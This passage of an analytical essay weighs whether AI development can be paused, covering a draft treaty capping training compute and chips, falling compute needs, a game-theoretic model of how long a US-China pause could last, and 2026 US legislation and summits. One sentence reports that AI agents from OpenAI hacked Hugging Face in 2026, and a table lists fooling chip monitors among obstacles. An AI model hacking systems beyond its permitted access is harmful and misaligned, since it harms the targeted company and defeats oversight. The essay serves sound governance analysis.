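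These events weaken one argument against campaigning. Balwit feared that calling for a pause would make longtermists lose influence, but they are unlikely to lose influence with Amodei or Altman by agreeing with them. The events also test Grace's guess that persuading the ten most relevant company leaders would bring a decent slowdown. Four of them have agreed in public, but each still needs the others, and probably China, to slow down too. For a donor, the growing support makes a campaign more likely to win but also less neglected, so an extra dollar may add less.

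### AI and the conditions for restraint

Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban were visible infrastructure, low demand and a single point of decision.

AI needs visible infrastructure only during training. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. (This Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and did not write the Mechanize essay.) A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and those of the best freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Controlling AI is therefore like controlling uranium enrichment during training, but more like controlling encryption software once there is a finished model that can be copied.

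Demand for AI is a strong reason to doubt that its development can be slowed. Companies expect enormous profits from it, and governments expect military and economic power. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Advocates of restraint reply, as Grace did, that hardly anyone wants a system that might kill them. This is a good reason to aim controls at superintelligence, but each step towards it is also a better product, and nobody can say in advance which step will be dangerous.

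The evidence on the number of decision-makers is mixed. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using equipment from a few suppliers, so a small number of companies and governments could delay everyone else. Few people have the necessary skills. The MIRI researchers who drafted an agreement on superintelligence estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a core group in the hundreds is critical. But the United States and China can each continue developing AI without the other's permission.

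By these criteria, AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons but easier than strong encryption. Many people hope to restrain it by controlling chips, because they are the only part of AI that is scarce, expensive and hard to copy.

### A draft agreement built on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for using this chokepoint. It includes a full treaty text, with many clauses based on arms control agreements. The treaty would limit the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, and the number of chips anyone may keep outside inspected buildings. Chips are counted in units of the H100, an Nvidia processor, sixteen of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

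| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
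| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

The limits on training and on chips support each other. A permitted private cluster of sixteen H100s running at full speed performs 10^22 operations in about a week, so it would take about two years to reach the training ceiling of 10^24. That ceiling is low, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models.

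Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. For any training run in the middle band, one American and one Chinese inspector would have to be on site and approve the run in writing after seeing the code and data. Both countries' intelligence services would also keep watch. To check that nobody was doing forbidden research, officials would interview scientists, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

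If one country suspected another of a violation, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could then demand entry to a site within 24 hours. Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters first.

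The enforcement clauses have a serious weakness, because an executive council has to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet veto at the Security Council weakened the ban on biological weapons. Enforcement would then depend on spying, whistleblowers and the threat of force. The threat might well deter a small country, but it is much less believable against a state with nuclear weapons, especially if the breach is small or the evidence is doubtful. Barnett answers that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be frightened enough to enforce the rules. That is plausible if the breach is flagrant, but less so if stopping it would require a war.

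Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose secrets and create powers that a government could abuse. They think the risk of tyranny is greater if a private company builds superintelligence first. They also write that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust. Their work is good evidence that somebody could write workable rules for the technology of 2025, but not that governments would accept them.

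### Why the chokepoint weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If the amount falls threefold a year, which is the historical rate Scher and colleagues use, and training takes the same length of time, then

chips needed after *t* years = chips needed now ÷ 3^*t*

Barnett reports estimates that the number of chips needed for a given task falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 after five years and 16 after about eight. Sixteen chips is the largest cluster that the draft lets people keep without monitoring. At the high estimate, the fall from 100,000 chips to 16 would take little more than two years.

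Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A government that watched only the average trend could be surprised by such an invention.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research as well as chips, although they call this "normally a bad idea". Slower research would help a great deal. If the annual reduction were 1.5-fold instead of threefold, the fall to 16 chips would take more than 21 years. But the restriction would be hard to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new method. It also relies on capable researchers being few enough to track. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing scientists will achieve little. The employees who signed "Pacing the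 Frontier" were worried about this kind of automation.

Another problem is that the draft controls training but lets people run existing models, on the assumption that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption was easier to accept in 2025. WLRN reports that in the summer of 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. That incident was far from a catastrophe, but once a model is dangerous to run, inspectors have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. Deleting the model would not remove the need for this monitoring, because a developer cannot prove to a rival that it kept no copy.

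*The Closing Window* uses these problems to argue for acting early. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and groups them under four headings: untracked hardware, training limits that stop working, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He also rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| How reversible | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; a dangerous model that somebody has built or released |
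| Difficult (6) | Chips that have spread too widely to find; training spread across many small clusters; a society that depends on AI |
| Reversible (4) | States that refuse inspections; lobbying by AI companies; weak enforcement; ways of fooling chip monitors |

Three of the four reversible items are political, and they are also the main reasons there is no agreement today. If Barnett is right, these political obstacles are less permanent than sceptics tend to think, and the technical possibility of control is more urgent. Governments can change their minds about inspections within a few years, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but a training method cannot be made secret again once it is widely known.

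He therefore recommends modest steps. Governments should find out where the chips are, keep chipmaking concentrated, pay for research on monitoring devices, require companies to report what their models can do, and keep talking to China. None of these steps stops any development. A government that doubts the danger could still take them as insurance, so they should be much easier to get adopted than a moratorium.

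A sceptic can draw a gloomier conclusion from the same analysis. If the window is closing and politics is slow, a campaign that begins now may win its treaty too late for it to be useful. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he can't show that they are still ahead. Keeping an option open is also worth little if no government would ever use it.

### How long a pause between rivals could last

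Suppose the United States and China did agree to pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how long each would have reason to keep its word. His model resembles the two-state game described earlier, but also accounts for how much time a country has to react when its rival cheats.

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. The trailing country gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries pause their research but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the more chips it has to use. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two, even though the visible gap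 would be the same.

Gan scores the outcomes for each country. Both get 2.5 if they pause and 1 if they race. A country that cheats and gets away with it scores 3.2. If its rival finds out in time, the two go back to racing and the cheat scores 1. With a chance *q* of discovery in time, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2 × *q*

Breaking the agreement is no better than keeping it, which is worth 2.5, once the chance of discovery, *q*, reaches about 32%. As the time for discovery shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep *q* that high. Each will spend at most 1.5, because a pause is worth only that much more to it than a race. At Gan's assumed prices, monitoring costs more than that once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

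| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

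Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them, so these dates are not forecasts. The table is more useful for showing which factors matter. Halving the cost of monitoring adds about a year to the pause, which supports Barnett's case for research on monitoring devices. Close rivals have the most trouble, which weakens the case for waiting until China has caught up before negotiating.

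The result also depends on how dangerous the two sides think a race would be. Gan also replaces his chosen risks with those of the scenario that supplied his other inputs, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The pause is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, and the rival knows this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after some months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

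Even a supportable pause may not be very safe. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time. The agreement holds because countries don't gain from cheating on average, but a government could miscalculate, and a single breach could be fatal. Racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so the model shows only that countries could cooperate, not that they would choose to.

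Advocates can point out that a pause has a time limit only because the countries keep adding chips. A treaty that froze the stock of chips would remove the cause, though chipmakers and their customers would strongly oppose it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would track new chips without ending their production. Gan is especially interested in a plan from the AI Futures Project for a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the main example supports, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, verified safety research or some other safeguard.

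In the model, the benefit of one country pausing alone depends on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it does, a 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which cuts it to 27%. If the follower's project stays dangerous after the leader has finished, the leader's pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. Anyone arguing for or against a unilateral pause therefore needs evidence from outside the model about which assumption is right.

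### What governments had done by December 2026

American voters seem to want more AI regulation than they have. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress has been slow to respond. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bills' authors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow".

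By early December there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
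| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, a federal centre could make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the resources that go into them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

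The draft shows that legislators can turn "slow down" into legal language, which few people would have predicted in 2021, but it is much weaker evidence that they will pass it. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its level each year, it will fall to about a fifth in those 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a stricter bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence. This is relinquishment in the strict sense, which has the least support in the historical record.

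The Trump administration rejects a slowdown but already exercises some control over AI. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releasing advanced models, and that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This counts against the claim that regulating AI is impossible, but a developer can undergo an audit without slowing its work.

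Talks between the United States and China have produced less. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump said on the same occasion that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and saw no reason to share anything. Trump treats this lead as a reason not to pause, although in Gan's model a lead of that size makes a pause possible.

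Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Xi urged both countries to keep AI "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

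Advocates can find it encouraging that the two leaders discussed limits on AI at all during a trade dispute. Arms control has often begun with hotlines and statements of principle, and Scher and colleagues want their agreement to begin with trust-building measures. Sceptics can answer that the Shenzhen promise concerns how armies use AI and does not limit how fast anyone develops it. Bessent said it would not affect the competition between the two countries. Neither government has offered to let the other inspect a data centre, and a promise about human involvement in military decisions would be very hard to verify without inspections.

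Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Barnett favours controls on chipmaking equipment because they keep production in a few places that inspectors could watch. But Bessent thinks China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though he believes it is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors under any later agreement will have to monitor a second chip industry, in the country whose consent the agreement needs most.
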